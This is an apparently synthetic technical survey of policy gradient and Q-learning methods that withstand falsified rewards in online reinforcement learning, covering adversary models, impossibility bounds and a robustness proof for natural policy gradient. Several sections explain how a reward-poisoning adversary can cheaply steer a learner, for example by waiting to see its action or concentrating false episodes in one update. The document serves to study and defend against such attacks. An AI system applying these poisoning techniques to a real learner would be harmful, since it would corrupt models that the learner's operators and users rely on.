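# Policy gradient methods that withstand corrupted rewards in online reinforcement learning

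## Learning by trial and error when some rewards are falsified

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes a numerical reward and a new situation, and over many rounds changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Nobody has to supply the right answers in advance, but everything the agent learns depends on the rewards it observes, and those often come from people with reasons to falsify them. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) mentions click fraud in online advertising and fake ratings in recommender systems. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) adds the non-malicious case of patients in a clinical trial who do not follow their prescriptions.

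Theorists treat all reward errors as the work of an adversary, because a guarantee against a deliberate opponent also covers accidents of the same extent. They then ask how good a policy the agent can still learn. Here the agent learns online, gathering its own data as it goes rather than working from a stored data set. Policy gradient methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly in the direction that seems to raise reward, are popular in practice. One of them, natural policy gradient, tolerates a fair amount of corruption unmodified.

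### The decision problem, with a small example

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution μ₀ of starting states, and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. Taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a), which may be random, and a transition model P gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

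For example, a recommender on a news site might treat each visit as an episode and each page view as a step. The state is the visitor's mood, interested or bored, and the action is to show an essay or a quiz. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Every visitor arrives interested. Interested visitors click an essay 30% of the time and stay interested. They click a quiz 50% of the time, but a quiz leaves them bored, and bored visitors never click anything again. After each page, the visitor leaves with probability 10%.

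The recommender's 10% stopping probability is equivalent to a discount factor γ of 0.9. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where s is the starting state and π the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that the sum stays finite when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) also interprets discounting as a process that stops for good with probability 1 − γ at every step. The step t places ahead then happens with probability γᵗ, which is its weight in the discounted sum. The expected number of steps, called the effective horizon, is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 pages for the recommender.

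The Q function, Q^π(s, a), is the expected discounted reward after action a in state s, if the agent follows π from then on. If π always shows essays, its value for an interested visitor is 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 clicks per visit, and so is Q^π(interested, essay). Opening with a quiz earns 0.5 clicks on the first page, more than the 0.3 from an essay, but nothing afterwards, so Q^π(interested, quiz) = 0.5. A recommender that always shows quizzes has a suboptimality (the true expected reward of the best policy minus its own) of 2.5 clicks per visit.

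The agent has to estimate these numbers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, use a simple estimator. The agent starts from the state and action in question, follows π, stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, and adds up the rewards without discounting. By the stopping argument above, the expected total is the Q value, but each falsified visit gives one false total.

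### Two families of learning algorithms

Value-based methods, as *GDI* (2021) describes them, learn the values of state-action pairs and select actions according to those values. The classic example is Q-learning. After action a in state s, with reward r and next state s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where α is a step size and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. A false reward enters through r. It can then spread, because the inflated entry may become the maximum in the updates of the states that lead to s.

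A policy gradient method keeps a policy with adjustable parameters θ and climbs the slope of its expected reward J. Sun (2022), in *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making*, a set of tutorial slides, gives the slope as

∇J = 1/(1 − γ) · E[∇ log π(a given s) · A(s, a)], with A(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

The expectation is over the states and actions that the policy visits. A is the advantage of an action over the policy's average in that state. The update raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. False rewards affect the update through the estimate of Q or A. In the version that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the agent makes T updates and collects M new episodes for each, for a total of K = TM episodes. No update reuses old false rewards, but each starts from a policy that those rewards helped to shape.

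### Falsified training and disturbed observations

The better-known attacks on reinforcement learning do not affect what the agent learns. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) gives the example of an attacker who changes some pixels in the image of the board in the video game Pong. The trained agent misreads the position and moves the wrong way, but its policy is unchanged, so it plays properly again once the image is clean. False rewards during training, by contrast, can corrupt the policy itself even when every observation is accurate, and the policy can stay wrong after the attacker has left. As an example, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, cite the chatbot Tay, which a group of Twitter users taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks shortly after its release.

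*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies agents that still adapt to new tasks after training, using a record of their recent rewards, so false rewards can mislead them at test time too. The methods below all learn by updating a policy or a table of values, and they receive the false rewards during that learning.

### Four properties of the adversary

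Papers on this problem define the adversary differently, and a guarantee against one adversary may be useless against another. The definitions differ mainly in what the adversary falsifies, how much of it, when it decides, and how large a false reward may be.

Some adversaries corrupt only the rewards, as when a fake click is added to a real visitor's page and the visitor carries on as before. A bot that conducts the whole visit also controls the transitions, because it determines which state comes next. Zhang and colleagues note that a hostile chatbot user likewise has full control over both for the length of a conversation. Corrupted transitions are the harder problem. In *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021) recount that algorithms can handle rewards that an adversary resets in every episode almost as well as fixed rewards,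 if the transitions stay fixed. When the transitions may also change in every episode, earlier work had shown that keeping the total loss small relative to the number of episodes is computationally hard, and later work showed that it is hard even with unlimited computation. In *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021) therefore keep separate totals for the two kinds of corruption. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) treats only corrupted transitions.

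The amount of corruption is given as either a share or a total. The contamination fraction ε is the share of all episodes that the adversary may falsify, so the number of false episodes grows in proportion to K. The corruption budget C is a total over the whole run, and guarantees stated in terms of C often mean little unless C grows more slowly than K. Lykouris and colleagues count corrupted episodes, so a visit with one fake click counts as much as a visit full of them. Chen and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues, add up the sizes of the changes instead. In these three papers, C mainly measures what the adversary did, rather than limiting what it may do. The learner does not know C, and the guarantee weakens as C rises.

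The share of corrupted time steps, written p here, is yet another quantity. If an adversary falsifies the reward for each page view independently with probability p = 1%, about 9% of the visits in the example contain at least one false reward, since a visit lasts ten pages on average. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) uses such a model, known as Huber contamination, in which chance determines which samples are corrupted and how many. An adversary that can choose episodes freely can do more harm with the same average share, for example by concentrating its falsifications in a single update.

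An adversary can need far fewer corrupted visits if it sees the learner's action before choosing the false rewards. Suppose the recommender opens one visit in ten with a quiz, as a trial, and shows essays at all other times. It compares the average clicks per visit after each opening, which without corruption are 3 for the essay and 0.5 for the quiz. An adversary that sees the action waits for a quiz opening and then reports a click on every page, for an average of ten per visit. The quiz looks better than the essay once the adversary does this in slightly more than 26% of quiz visits, or 2.6% of all visits. An adversary that moves first has to fix its false rewards before it knows the opening. Its best plan is to report a reward of 1 wherever the quiz leads and 0 for essays shown to interested visitors, and it must then corrupt 20% of all visits to make the quiz look as good as the essay.

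Di and Gu describe the same weakness in bandit problems, which are decision problems with a single state. Many bandit algorithms divide each observed reward by the probability of the action that produced it, to compensate for trying some actions less often. For an action with probability 1%, a false reward of 1 then shifts the estimate by 100. An adversary that must act before the action is chosen cannot exploit this, because the action is chosen only 1% of the time, which cancels the large weight in expectation. An adversary that sees the action first can wait and falsify the reward only when that action is chosen. Lykouris and colleagues consider an intermediate adversary, which observes the agent's randomised policy for the coming episode but must act before the episode starts. Chen and colleagues give separate results for an adversary that decides before it sees the chosen policy and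 for one that decides after seeing each action.

Corruption is bounded if false rewards stay within the normal range and unbounded if they can be any number. The distinction hardly matters when the range of honest rewards is known. Wei and colleagues note that the learner can then project an impossible reward back into the plausible range, which turns unbounded corruption into bounded corruption. For example, a recommender rewarded for clicks can cap a reward of 1,000,000 for one page at 1. But if it is rewarded for sales, there is no obvious ceiling, and a low cap would also cut the rewards from honest large orders. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by assuming only that honest rewards have a mean between 0 and 1 and limited variance. A single false reward of 1,000,000 among 1,000 quiz visits raises their average by about 1,000, so the learner cannot rely on a plain average.

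Another way to limit the size of the corruption is to let the adversary change every reward, but each by at most Δ. Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions on the step sizes, the values Q-learning learns then end up within Δ/(1 − γ) of the true optimal ones. The essay and the quiz differ in value by 2.5, so changes below 0.125 per page cannot reverse their order, because each value is then off by less than 0.125/0.1 = 1.25, half the difference. The bound grows with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), because small errors in reward add up over it.

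### The ε-contamination model

Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, has long used a model in which an adversary inspects a data set and replaces a fraction ε of it. Online learning also requires specifying the order in which the learner and the adversary act, which this model omits. Zhang and colleagues specify it in a three-part definition.

1. The adversary has full knowledge of the MDP and of the learning algorithm, and observes the whole history of interaction.
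2. At every time step t it observes the state sₜ, the action aₜ, and the honest reward and next state that the environment returns. It may then replace that reward with any real number and that next state with any state.
3. If learning ends after K episodes, the adversary may have contaminated at most εK of them.

In the example, a click farm knows how the recommender learns, sees which article it shows and how the visitor responds, and then decides whether to substitute its own response. The definition lets the adversary falsify every step of a contaminated episode and spread the contaminated episodes unevenly across updates. With ε = 1%, T = 100 updates and M = 100 episodes per update, the adversary can falsify 100 of the 10,000 episodes. It can falsify one in each update, or all 100 in a single update and leave the other 99 updates clean. If ε⁽ᵗ⁾ is the share of false episodes in update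 t, the constraint is only that these shares average at most ε over the T updates. Any proof of robustness must therefore cover the uneven cases.

Zhang and colleagues call this model strictly stronger than those of earlier work. In most of that work, the adversary chooses a reward function or a whole MDP before the episode begins, and a learner can partly counter it by acting at random. Here the adversary reacts to the action the agent took. It can also replace rewards and states with arbitrary values, whereas those earlier adversaries had to draw them from the reward function or MDP they had chosen. The number of corrupted episodes also grows in proportion to K, so longer training does not reduce their share. Chen and colleagues, in the same year, also study an adversary that decides after each action, but their guarantee does not hold when a constant share of episodes is corrupted.

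| Work | Falsified | Measure of amount | Time of decision | Size of a false reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | rewards and transitions | number of corrupted episodes | before the episode | 0 to 1 per step |
| Chen and colleagues | rewards and transitions | size of change, separate totals | before the episode, or after each action | counts towards the total |
| Wei and colleagues | rewards and transitions | size of change | before the episode | within the normal range |
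| Di and Gu | rewards (single state) | size of change | after the action | change of at most 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | rewards and transitions | share ε of episodes | after the action | any real number |

### Converting regret to suboptimality, and ε to C

Results in this field come in two forms. Work on policy gradient mostly bounds the suboptimality of the policy that comes out at the end. Work on value-based methods mostly bounds regret, the suboptimality summed over all episodes:

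Regret(K) = (V⋆ − V¹) + (V⋆ − V²) + … + (V⋆ − Vᴷ),

where V⋆ is the value of the best policy and Vᵏ that of the policy in episode k. The values here count true rewards. Some papers charge the learner in falsified rewards instead, and in bandits, as *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes, the two versions differ by at most 2C.

A learner can convert regret into suboptimality by keeping all K policies and drawing one uniformly at random at the end. The expected suboptimality of the drawn policy is then the average regret, Regret(K)/K. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that if regret is at most f·K^(1−α), where f does not depend on K, suboptimality is of order f·K^(−α). With α = 1/2, the usual case without corruption, regret grows like √K, and halving the suboptimality takes four times as many episodes. The monograph *Statistical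 Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same construction. Zhang and colleagues also output a uniform mixture, taken over the policies from their T updates. Every update uses the same number of episodes, so averaging over updates is equivalent to averaging over episodes.

The conversion holds only in expectation, so the drawn policy can lose many more clicks per visit than the average regret. Suppose the recommender shows only quizzes for its first 400 visits and only essays for the remaining 9,600. Its regret is 400 × 2.5 = 1,000 clicks, an average of 0.1 per visit. The draw gives a perfect policy 96% of the time and one that loses 2.5 clicks per visit the other 4%. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that for this conversion to guarantee a suboptimality below some target with probability 1 − δ, the expected average regret has to fall below δ times the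 target. For 95% confidence, it has to fall below a twentieth of the target.

Converting a contamination fraction ε to a corruption budget C is simpler. If C counts corrupted episodes, then C = εK, where K is the total number of episodes. If C sums the sizes of the changes, each corrupted episode adds the total change made within it. Under Chen and colleagues' measure, with rewards between 0 and 1 and H steps per episode, changes to rewards alone can then bring C to εHK.

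If a constant fraction ε of K episodes is corrupted, and each corrupted episode adds 1 to C, then C = εK. Substituting this into a regret bound and dividing by K gives a bound on average suboptimality per episode. The table below shows the result for four forms of bound that Wei and colleagues compare, with K = 1,000,000. It omits constants, logarithms and the size of the problem. Total reward per episode is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a suboptimality bound above 1 gives no information.

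| Form of the regret bound | Source of the form | Suboptimality at C = 50 | Suboptimality at ε = 1% (C = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + C)√K + C² | Lykouris and colleagues | 0.05 | 110 |
| √K + C² | Chen and colleagues | 0.004 | 100 |
| √((1 + C)K) | Wei and colleagues, linear MDPs | 0.007 | 0.1 |
| √K + C | Wei and colleagues, small MDPs | 0.001 | 0.011 |

With 50 bad episodes in a million, all four bounds are informative. When 1% of episodes are bad, the bounds with C² are uninformative and get worse with more training, because C²/K = ε²K grows with K. Sun makes the same observation about the bounds of Lykouris and colleagues at C = εK. The other two bounds level off as K grows, one at about √ε and the other at about ε. Both assume an adversary that moves first and false rewards within the normal range, so arithmetic alone is not enough to extend them to the ε-contamination model.

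## What no algorithm can achieve under corruption

Zhang and colleagues prove that under the ε-contamination model, where an adversary can falsify a share ε of episodes, no algorithm can reliably push its suboptimality much below ε/(1 − γ), even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two decision processes that require different actions. The adversary makes one produce the same data as the other, so the learner can only guess which one it faces.

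### A loss proportional to ε

Both processes have three states and two actions. The agent begins each episode in a start state, and only its action there matters. It then moves to either a winning state, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, or a losing state, which gives 0, and stays there for the rest of the episode. One action, called the known action, leads to the winning state with probability 1/2 in both processes. The other, the unknown action, leads there with probability (1 − ε)/2 in process A and (1 + ε)/2 in process B. The best policy therefore takes the known action in A and the unknown action in B.

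Reaching the winning state is worth γ/(1 − γ), because the rewards start one step after the choice. The two actions differ by ε/2 in their chance of winning, so choosing the wrong one lowers the expected return by γε/(2(1 − γ)) in either process. Zhang and colleagues give this loss as ε/(2(1 − γ)), omitting the factor γ, which is close to 1 when episodes are long.

In A, the adversary has to make the unknown action appear to win as often as it does in B. A coupling, which runs both processes on the same random numbers, shows how many episodes this takes. Let a number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, decide each trial of the unknown action. The action wins in A if U is at most (1 − ε)/2, and in B if U is at most (1 + ε)/2. The results differ only when U falls between the two thresholds, which happens with probability ε. The action then loses in A but would have won in B, so the adversary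 reports the winning state and rewards of 1 for the rest of the episode. The adversary can achieve the same effect without knowing U by turning each loss into a win with probability 2ε/(1 + ε). The data then look exactly like uncorrupted data from B.

If the agent always takes the unknown action, the adversary needs εK falsifications on average, which equals its budget, but it may need more by chance. The median of a binomial count equals its mean when the mean is a whole number, so the budget suffices with probability at least 1/2. The budget is at least as likely to suffice if the agent sometimes takes the known action. As long as it suffices, the agent sees the same data in A, where the adversary interferes, as in B, where it does nothing. The agent therefore chooses the same action in both, and that action is wrong in one of them. The probabilities of a wrong choice in A and in B add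 up to at least 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more.

This argument does not depend on K, so more training does not help. The figure is 1/4 because the budget only just suffices on average. If the two processes are slightly closer together than the budget allows, the risk of exhausting the budget goes to zero as K grows, and the guaranteed probability of error in one of them approaches 1/2.

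With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the unknown action wins 49.5% of the time in A and 50.5% in B. Over 10,000 trials of that action, the adversary turns about 100 losses, roughly one in fifty, into false wins, adding them to some 4,950 real ones. Choosing the wrong action then lowers the discounted reward by about 0.5 (0.495 with the factor γ), where the highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Corrupting one episode in a hundred thus causes a loss of about half a percent of the maximum.

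The constant applies to a learner that commits to one action. A policy that chooses each of the two actions with equal probability loses half as much, about 0.25, in both processes. No policy can lose less than that in both, so randomizing halves the limit but does not change its order.

An adversary that must act before it knows the honest result can use the same trick, but for a given ε it can hide a difference only about half as large. In about half of the episodes where it decides that the unknown action will win, the action would have won anyway. The limit of order ε therefore also applies to the setting of Wei and colleagues. Their bound for small MDPs levels off at about ε, so its dependence on ε is the best possible.

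### The same limit with only the rewards falsified

The proof relies on falsified transitions, but false rewards alone are enough. The following variant uses Zhang and colleagues' argument but is not in their paper. It adds a disputed state, where the reward is 1 at every step in A and 0 in B. The unknown action now leads to the disputed state with probability ε, and the known action leads to the winning state with probability ε/2. Otherwise, each action leads to the losing state.

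In A the unknown action is worth γε/(1 − γ), twice as much as the known action, and in B it is worth nothing. The wrong choice again reduces the agent's value by γε/(2(1 − γ)), or 0.495 with the numbers above. To make A look like B, the adversary reports 0 for every reward in the disputed state, which the agent enters in at most a fraction ε of episodes on average. The adversary changes only rewards and keeps them between 0 and 1, so the same limit applies to methods that only have to withstand bounded reward corruption. This variant requires an adversary that sees where the agent is. An adversary that moves first cannot tell when the agent will reach the disputed state, so it would have to falsify that state's reward in every episode.

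### A larger limit when honest rewards have no ceiling

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, setting 1% of them to 0 lowers their average by at most 0.01. When rewards have no upper bound, the same corruption can lower the average by much more. Suppose that each episode is a single step and that one action, or arm, gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Its mean reward is 0.1 and its variance is just under 1. An adversary that may falsify 1% of episodes can replace each reward of 10 with 0, so that the arm appears to have a mean reward of 0.

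If honest rewards have standard deviation σ, a share ε of them can be as large as σ/√ε, and together these contribute ε · σ/√ε = σ√ε to the mean. With σ = 1, this contribution is 0.1 at ε = 0.01 and 0.01 at ε = 0.0001, where it is a hundred times ε.

*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) proves a limit of this kind for estimates of the optimal Q function. In its model, the reward at each time step is corrupted with probability p, and the corruption can be arbitrarily large. The proof uses two processes, each with one state and one action. The true reward is usually 0, but with probability p/(4(1 − p)) it is σ/√p in process 1 and −σ/√p in process 2. The adversary adds false rewards of the same size, mostly with the opposite sign, so that the two processes look identical. The table shows the result for p = 0.01 and σ = 1.

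| Reward | Honest, process 1 | Honest, process 2 | Observed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 99.75% | 99.75% | 99% |
| −10 | 0% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Mean | 0.025 | −0.025 | 0 |

The true Q values of the processes differ by at least σ√p/(2(1 − γ)). For any estimator, the error in one of the processes exceeds σ√p/(8(1 − γ)) with probability at least 1/4. At γ = 0.99 and σ√p = 0.1, that is an error of 1.25. The limit holds for any number of samples, even if the learner observes a reward for every state and action at every step. Maity and Mitra's own robust Q-learning algorithm has a guarantee with the same dependence on p, so the √p cannot be an artefact of a weak proof.

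The limit shrinks as the uncorrupted rewards become less noisy. If an action in a given state always gives the same reward before corruption, and fewer than half of the observations are corrupted, the median observation is eventually the true reward. Maity and Mitra point out that the learner then recovers the true rewards exactly, however large the corrupted ones are.

Their theorem is about estimation, since its process has only one action, and is not about policy gradient methods. By inference, though, it should also limit any policy gradient method that assumes only bounded variance. Suppose that in one world the arm that gives 10 with probability 0.01 is available alongside a second arm that always gives 0.05, and that in another world the first arm never gives a reward. An adversary that erases the first arm's rewards makes the two worlds look the same, and choosing the wrong arm loses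 0.05 in expected reward per episode in either. The budget argument from the proof of the order-ε limit still applies, so in one of the worlds the learner errs with probability at least 1/4. Both worlds satisfy the assumptions of Zhang and colleagues about uncorrupted rewards. The argument depends only on the data the learner receives, so it applies whether the algorithm uses them to fit Q values or to estimate a gradient.

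For general ε, the unavoidable loss in this one-step problem is of order σ√ε. Filtered Policy Gradient, which Zhang and colleagues designed for unbounded corruption, guarantees a loss of at most order ε^(1/4). Ignoring constants, at ε = 0.01 the guarantee is 0.32 and the lower bound is 0.1, so a better algorithm or a stronger impossibility proof may be possible.

In longer episodes, it matters whether corruption is counted per step or per episode. If each step is corrupted with a small probability p, about p/(1 − γ) of all episodes are affected. Corrupting a share ε of episodes therefore corresponds to p of about ε(1 − γ), which turns Maity and Mitra's limit of order σ√p/(1 − γ) into one of order σ√(ε/(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.99, this limit is ten times its one-step value, while the order-ε limit is a hundred times its one-step value. Ignoring constants, the √ε limit is larger than the order-ε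 limit when σ² exceeds ε/(1 − γ).

### Environments that resist cheap poisoning

A worst-case limit guarantees only that some environment is bad for the learner. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) instead classify individual environments by whether an adversary that falsifies only rewards can impose a policy of its choosing with little corruption.

Their answer covers linear MDPs, where the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear in a feature vector for each state-action pair. The corruption budget C is the sum of the sizes of all changes to the rewards. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than K, the number of episodes. An environment is attackable if the adversary can make any no-regret learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, with C also growing more slowly than K.

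To test whether an environment is attackable, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues solve a convex optimisation problem. They search for a false reward function, linear in the same features and with parameters of limited size, that meets two conditions in every state the target policy visits. The target policy's actions must keep their honest rewards, and each must have a higher Q value than every alternative by some margin. The environment is attackable if and only if the largest possible margin is positive.

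A positive margin m limits the corruption the attack needs because the adversary alters rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy. Under the false rewards, the target policy is the best one, and each departure adds at least m to the learner's regret. A learner with regret R therefore departs at most about R/m times, and the total corruption is proportional to the number of departures.

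Suppose a recommender makes one decision per episode and predicts click rates as a linear function of article length. Its articles of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 words have true click rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. An adversary that wants to promote the shortest article can leave its rate unchanged and report 10% and 0% for the other two, which puts the shortest ahead by 10 percentage points. The adversary cannot promote the middle article with little corruption, because a linear model's prediction for 2,000 words is always the average of the other two predictions and so can never be strictly the highest.

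A recommender that kept a separate average for each article would lack this protection, because the adversary could lower the averages of the shortest and longest articles together. The theorem is also limited to one learner. It proves that poisoning requires a large amount of corruption when the margin is zero or less, but only for LSVI-UCB, which fits a linear model and adds a bonus for exploration. "Intrinsically robust" therefore means that at least one ordinary algorithm resists poisoning in that environment, though others may fail there.

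Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks and a grid game, using linear representations learned by a neural network. When the representation had a positive margin, the learner adopted the behaviour the adversary intended, such as making a running robot run backwards, in 97% to 100% of cases. When it did not, the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases. The same task could have a positive margin or not, depending on the representation a particular training run produced, so the test's result applies to the representation rather than the task itself. The test is also sensitive to noise when the margin is close to zero. In synthetic environments with such margins, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the reward parameters cut its accuracy from 98% to 60%, while accuracy on clear cases stayed at 98% or above.

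The worst-case limits still apply despite this robustness, because it rules out only attacks whose total corruption is a vanishing share of K. The ε-contamination adversary can corrupt more than that. It may also aim only to cause a modest loss, without forcing the learner to adopt a particular policy.

In attackable environments, an ordinary learner can perform far below the best that the limits allow. A learner whose regret is about √K has a regret of about 10,000 over 100 million episodes, so with a margin of 0.1 it departs from the target policy at most about 100,000 times. By falsifying rewards in those episodes, 0.1% of the total, the adversary can keep the learner on the target policy in the other 99.9%, and that policy may be arbitrarily poor. A learner that explores more can force the adversary to falsify more episodes, since the adversary has to falsify the rewards of every departure,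 but the extra exploration also reduces the learner's reward when nobody is attacking.

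## Natural policy gradient when false rewards are bounded

Natural policy gradient is a standard learning algorithm with no built-in defence against corruption. Zhang and colleagues prove that its suboptimality under the ε-contamination model is still at most of order √ε if every false reward lies between 0 and 1. The adversary can still do everything else the model allows. The proof first bounds how much errors in the Q function can increase the agent's suboptimality, and then bounds the errors that false rewards can cause.

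### The algorithm as a loop

The agent starts with a policy that gives every action the same probability. It then makes T updates, each in three steps.

1. The agent runs M episodes. Each begins with a state and action drawn from a fixed reset distribution ν, after which the agent follows its current policy. At every step it records the current state and action with probability 1 − γ. It then estimates the recorded pair's Q value as described earlier, by following the policy until a random stop and adding up the rewards. Call this total Q̂.
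2. Every pair has a known feature vector φ(s, a) of length at most 1. The agent looks for the weight vector w, of length at most W, that minimises the sum of (Q̂ − w·φ(s, a))² over the M samples.
3. In every state, the agent multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η w·φ(s, a)), where η is a step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the recommender from the earlier example has a separate feature for each state and action. The least-squares fit is then the average total for each pair. If the recommender shows essays and quizzes equally often, showing an interested visitor an essay is worth 0.95 clicks and showing a quiz is worth 0.5. With η = 1, the update multiplies the odds of an essay by exp(0.45), or about 1.57, which raises its probability from 50% to 61%. This makes essays more valuable, because visitors who stay interested now see more of them, and the next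 update raises the probability to 73%.

The name comes from the original algorithm, which multiplies the policy gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) explain that solving a least-squares problem with advantages as the targets gives the same direction. Zhang and colleagues fit Q values instead. The two variants make identical updates when the linear fit is exact, because Q values and advantages differ only by a constant in each state, which disappears when the action probabilities are rescaled. In both variants, rewards affect the policy only through the regression, so bounding the damage to the regression is enough.

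### The assumptions about Q and the reset distribution

The first assumption is that every policy's Q function is linear in the features, with a weight vector of Euclidean norm at most W. This always holds for linear MDPs and for a table with one entry per state-action pair. In a table with S states and |A| actions, W can be as large as √(S|A|)/(1 − γ), because each entry can reach 1/(1 − γ). When the Q function is not linear, the analysis by Agarwal and colleagues for uncorrupted data includes an additional error term that more samples do not remove.

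The second assumption is that ν covers the states that the best policy visits. Let d⋆ be the distribution that draws states as often as the best policy visits them and then draws an action uniformly. The relative condition number is

κ = max over w of (wᵀ Σ_d⋆ w) / (wᵀ Σ_ν w),

where Σ_ν is the average of φφᵀ under ν, and Σ_d⋆ is the same average under d⋆. A difference between two linear fits that has mean square 1 under ν can therefore have a mean square of at most κ under d⋆. In a table, κ is the largest ratio d⋆(s, a)/ν(s, a).

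The recommender's best policy shows only essays, so its visitors are always interested. The distribution d⋆ puts half its weight on showing an interested visitor an essay and half on showing one a quiz. If the reset distribution does the same, κ is 1. If it spreads its weight evenly over all four pairs, including the two with a bored visitor, κ is 2. If it always starts with an interested visitor but tries a quiz 1% of the time, κ is 50, and if it never tries a quiz, κ is infinite.

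Sun notes that κ can be as small as 1 when ν comes from expert demonstrations, but the slides define κ using the best policy's own actions. With uniform actions, as in the paper, demonstrations may not be enough, because an expert recommender never shows a quiz. Agarwal and colleagues prove that some ν with κ at most d always exists, where d is the number of features. This ν can be constructed from the features alone and needs at most d² different starting pairs, but the agent must be able to start from those pairs. A simulator usually allows this, but a live website can't control whether a visitor arrives bored. A version of the algorithm that explores doesn't need ν, but its guarantee is weaker.

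### What an inaccurate Q function costs

Let eₜ be the mean squared error of the fitted Q function in update t, averaged over the distribution from which the agent draws its samples. The regret lemma, which Zhang and colleagues adapt from Agarwal and colleagues, bounds the summed suboptimality of the T policies in expectation:

Σₜ (V⋆ − V⁽ᵗ⁾) ≤ W√(2T log |A|)/(1 − γ) + Σₜ √(4|A|κeₜ/(1 − γ)³).

The first term accounts for the reward the agent loses while learning. It remains even with perfect estimates, because the agent starts from a uniform policy and moves in small steps. It shrinks like 1/√T when divided by T. The second term accounts for the error in each update.

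The proof tracks how far the current policy is from the best one. For a best policy that always takes one action per state, this distance is the average of −log π(best action given s) over the states that the best policy visits. It starts at log |A| and is never negative. Each update reduces it by at least η times the estimated advantage of the best actions, minus a correction of at most η²W²/2. Over T updates, the estimated advantages therefore sum to at most log |A|/η + ηTW²/2. The step size η = √(2 log |A|/(W²T)) minimizes this bound, giving W√(2T log |A|). If the estimates were exact, the average advantage of the best actions would equal (1 − γ)(V⋆ − V⁽ᵗ⁾), so dividing by 1 − γ gives the learning term.

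The error term accounts for the difference between estimated and true advantages. The regression is accurate on average over the agent's samples, but the proof requires accuracy in the states that the best policy visits. Changing from the first distribution to the second multiplies the squared error by at most κ/(1 − γ). The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the agent records the starting pair itself with probability only 1 − γ. A factor of |A| also appears because d⋆ draws actions uniformly, while the proof must cover the actions that the best policy and the current policy choose.

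The lemma holds for any sequence of weight vectors whose norms are at most W, even one partly chosen by an adversary. A bad update may push the policy away from the best one, but the lemma accounts for this in that update's error term. The bound on w also means that one update can change the odds between two actions by a factor of at most exp(2ηW). With two actions and T = 10,000, this factor is 1.024, so even an update based entirely on false episodes changes the odds by at most 2.4%.

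*Linear Convergence for Natural Policy Gradient with Log-linear Policy Parametrization* (2022) analyses a version that converges geometrically, which is faster than 1/√T, and its error term has the same dependence on |A| and κ. But the analysis assumes that a single bound on the regression error holds in every update. An adversary can violate this bound by concentrating its false episodes, so the result does not directly extend to the ε-contamination model.

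### How far false rewards can move the fit

In a corrupted episode, the adversary can determine which pair the agent records and what total follows. The total is limited because false rewards are at most 1 per step and the agent's own random rule decides when to stop. With probability at least 1 − δ, none of the M episodes adds up rewards for more than

H = log(M/δ)/log(1/γ)

steps. For γ = 0.9, M = 10,000 and δ = 1%, H is 131, about thirteen times the average.

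The squared error of one sample has gradient 2(w·φ − Q̂)φ with respect to w. The gradient's length is at most 2(W + H), so replacing an honest sample with a false one moves the average gradient over M samples by at most 4(W + H)/M. If the adversary corrupts a share εₜ of the episodes in update t, it moves the average gradient by at most 4(W + H)εₜ, whichever samples it picks. The bound applies the cap H to honest totals too, so honest rewards must also lie between 0 and 1.

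The fitted weights minimise the corrupted average error, which therefore has no downhill direction left within the permitted region. The true expected error can still have a downhill slope at that point, but only as large as the shift that the adversary caused, plus sampling noise. Since the squared error is convex and the correct weights are at most 2W away, the excess error is at most the slope times this distance. Zhang and colleagues obtain, with high probability,

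eₜ ≤ 4(W² + WH)(εₜ + √(8 log(4d/δ)/M)).

Larger batches remove the noise but not the term with εₜ. If false rewards were unbounded, one sample could move the gradient arbitrarily far, so Filtered Policy Gradient replaces least squares with SEVER, a robust regression method.

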